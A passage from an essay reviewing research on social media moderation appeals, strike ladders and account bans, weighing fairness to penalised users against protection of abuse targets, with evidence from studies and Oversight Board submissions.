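*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that compared different forms of appeal with having no appeal at all. None of the appeal designs made people see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

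The appeals participants wrote help explain this. They disputed the decision, but also objected to the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. A reviewer can restore a post but can't address the other complaints. In design workshops reported in *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), users asked for people like themselves to be represented in the process, better communication and more compassion.

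*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites more encouraging evidence from a study of automated decisions outside social media, in which being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer. Appeals also correct mistakes, regardless of how people feel about the process.

Reviewers' time limits how carefully they can consider appeals. *AppealMod* (2023) describes a system for Reddit communities, where volunteer moderators handle appeals. A bot asks banned users for more information, and moderators see each appeal once it is complete. They replied to 80% of completed appeals, compared with 60% under the ordinary process. Some of the difference must come from which users completed their appeals, and the study did not ask users whether they thought the extra step was fair. But such a form could help innocent users make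 their case, especially those who don't know what information a reviewer needs.

### A human or a machine

Some banned users want a person to review their case, but the experiments only partly support the idea that human involvement makes decisions feel fairer. The study outside social media found no evidence that human oversight affected perceived fairness. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), which examines the removal of Arabic posts from Facebook, cites research finding that explanations of removals improved users' later behaviour about equally whether a moderator or a bot wrote them. Reddit users were also more likely to comply after a bot removed their content than after a human moderator did.

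Katsaros, Kim and Tyler conclude in their review *Does Justice Need a Human Face?* that a platform can build an explanation, a chance to respond and respectful treatment into an automated process. This is plausible for a first warning but less reassuring for a permanent ban, because an automated reply can feel respectful and still repeat the original mistake. The main reason to have a person review the final appeal is to catch errors, and surveys of how users feel can't show how many errors a person would catch.

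Meta ran an experiment in 2021 on telling users about automation, and the lecture slides on the Nextdoor study call for platforms to publish such results. These results would be more useful than most of the studies above because they concern real penalties.

### A way back that requires a confession

At the time of the Twitter survey, penalised users could see that they had to acknowledge the violation and delete the tweet to unlock their accounts. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) describes this from the user's side. Twitter showed only the offending tweet, rejected one appeal and did not answer another, and the only way to regain access was to admit the violation. The essay calls the procedure a "performance of punishment".

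Letting users regain access by deleting a post and admitting a violation is quick and fairly lenient for those who broke the rule, but it means that falsely admitting a violation is the fastest way back for those who didn't. It also damages the platform's records, since a disputed violation looks like an admitted one. A platform could avoid this by letting users delete the post and return while recording that they dispute the violation.

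*Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (2024) asked 200 American users of Reddit and Twitter about retributive moderation, which punishes the rule-breaker, and restorative moderation, which tries to repair the harm and keep the person in the community. They saw restorative moderation as fairer for legal posts that broke a rule than for illegal posts. They saw retributive moderation of illegal posts as fairer on Twitter, where the company enforces the rules, than on Reddit, where volunteers do most of the enforcement.

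Lindsay Blackwell, then a researcher on Twitter's safety team, said in a 2021 company post that offenders whom a community welcomes back often become "very good advocates for the rules". She had heard this repeatedly in her interviews with them. People who agree to discuss their offence with a researcher are probably more reflective than most, so her interviews don't show how common such advocates are.

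### What moderation professionals want to change

Blackwell later ran the workshops behind *Content Moderation Futures* in June and July 2022, with 33 people who had a combined 230 years of experience in moderation. They included current and former staff of Meta, Twitter, Google and Discord, as well as academics, volunteer moderators and campaigners. She recruited partly from people she already knew, and most participants were Western, white and highly educated.

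They complained that uniform penalties are too harsh for people who mean well and too lenient for those who keep offending. A product manager at Meta contrasted a user who needs only some guidance with one who is on a seventh account and acting in bad faith.

A research manager at Meta, arguing for second chances, claimed that many violators offend once and stop after some education. Katsaros, who also took part and had worked at Facebook and Twitter, said his analyses of several platforms had found repeat offenders to be "an exceedingly small percent of people". Neither gave figures. Katsaros's own Twitter survey supports the claim only for the most persistent offenders, since 2% of respondents broke the rules three or more times in the next 90 days but 22% did so at least once.

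Others thought platforms were too soft. A *Washington Post* journalist who had looked into the biggest spreaders of false claims about the 2020 American election said that only a third had lost their accounts. A volunteer moderator on Twitch and Discord said that in a chat with 1,000 people, one person's good intentions can't outweigh a bad day for the other 999. The Meta research manager who favoured second chances also warned that some behaviour, such as content about eating disorders or radicalisation, gets steadily worse while the platform responds the same way each time.

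A data scientist at Twitter tried to satisfy both camps with a pyramid based on the criminologist John Braithwaite's idea of responsive regulation. The platform starts with mild measures and adds stronger ones as the risk of harm grows. In this model, people who keep offending after several chances reveal their intentions, which justifies severe penalties such as banning their devices. Strike ladders mostly escalate by applying the same kind of penalty for longer, whereas the pyramid would also change the kind of response. It would work badly for a user whom a classifier keeps misreading, because the classifier's repeated mistakes would look like the user's bad intentions.

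### Testimony from banned users

In a public comment on the Oversight Board's first account case, an American described losing a Facebook account he had used for years to an unexplained ban in January 2026. Meta told him that his request for review had failed and that he could not make another. The only cause he could think of was a group he had once run in support of kratom, a plant-based drug, but the group had been inactive since about 2018. Meta gave him no case number to pass on to anyone who might investigate. He also lost years of messages with his wife. He wrote that many other users were reporting quick refusals, but that he couldn't verify their reports.

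An Italian told the Oversight Board that Meta had suspended a page he had run for over ten years because of a trademark complaint. The complainant then withdrew the claim on Meta's own form, but the page owner said Meta still refused to restore the page. On YouTube, by contrast, a strike disappears when the copyright owner retracts the claim. He couldn't appeal to the Board either, because Meta classed the case as ineligible. Another commenter pointed out that people use Facebook to log in to other services, so a ban can lock them out of those too.

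*‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* reports on interviews with people who lost Instagram and TikTok accounts, particularly transgender users and sex workers. They found the appeals opaque and unjust. The study describes the system as an "algorithmic cop, jury and judge" and finds that gaps in the appeals process leave room for fraud and scams.

None of this shows how common such bans are. If 500 of the people who wrote to the Board had lost their accounts by mistake, Meta could have wrongly banned 5,000 people, of whom one in ten wrote in, or five million, of whom one in ten thousand did. The Board accepted comments for only 14 days, and most banned users probably never heard of the case. Some who wrote in may have been lying, since a person whom Meta rightly banned for child abuse material has every reason to deny it.

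The comments are better evidence of flaws in the procedure, because an outsider can check some of those without knowing whether the user was innocent. For example, SMEX, a group that defends digital rights in West Asia and North Africa, quotes in its submission a Meta help page stating that the company can't restore accounts it disabled for severe violations. If Meta applies that literally, people accused of the most serious violations have no useful appeal. SMEX wants Meta to give reasons for every restriction and to guarantee every user at least one human review, by someone other than the original reviewer. It also argues that Meta should ban users only as a last resort, and only where there is a risk of real-life harm.

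SMEX's helpdesk figures have the same limits as the comments. In 2025, 74% of its requests for help concerned moderation or suspensions, but this doesn't measure how often platforms suspend users.

### What leniency costs the people whom offenders target

Most of this research asks the person who received the penalty. Digital Rights Foundation's *Board to Review for First Time Meta Approach to Disabling Accounts* (2026), a submission in the same case, gives more attention to the targets of abuse, especially women journalists. It says that abusers return repeatedly on new accounts or use software that hides their location, and that abuse moves easily between platforms. Meta asks the outside groups that flag dangerous posts for extensive evidence of imminent physical harm, which often exists only after someone has been attacked.

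The Foundation also objects that platforms give low priority to abusive posts that resurface months or years later. Such posts can restart a campaign against the same person. This exposes a drawback of strike expiry, since a strike may stop counting against the author while the post can still harm its target. Meta's practice of giving no strike for most violations in posts more than 90 days old has the same drawback. A platform could keep strike expiry and still promptly remove old posts that resurface.

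Campaigners object to wrongful bans as well as missed abuse. The Foundation reports that Meta often wrongly bans journalists and human rights defenders, sometimes for alleged child abuse material, without a meaningful explanation or appeal. SMEX says Meta has repeatedly suspended activists and women who reported on violence against Syrian minorities, while leaving up accounts that incited it. These groups attribute both problems to the same failure to understand context, and a general amnesty would fix neither.

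Targets of abuse don't always want the harshest penalty either. The Foundation cites a 2021 survey of 832 Americans aged 14 to 24, in which 62% favoured an apology from the harasser. Only 20% trusted social media companies to reach a fair resolution, while 41% did not. An apology that an offender must give to recover an account may mean little. Contact with the offender could also be dangerous for someone like the journalist in the Oversight Board's case, so the target would need to be able to refuse the apology.

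Targets and offenders are often the same people. On Nextdoor, 64% of users who had lost posts had also reported someone else's, and 48% of those who had reported posts had lost some of their own. Many users therefore have reason to want a fair hearing when the platform accuses them and firm action when somebody abuses them. But the journalist whom the Instagram user threatened had broken no rule, and giving him a second chance would have put her safety at risk without benefiting her.
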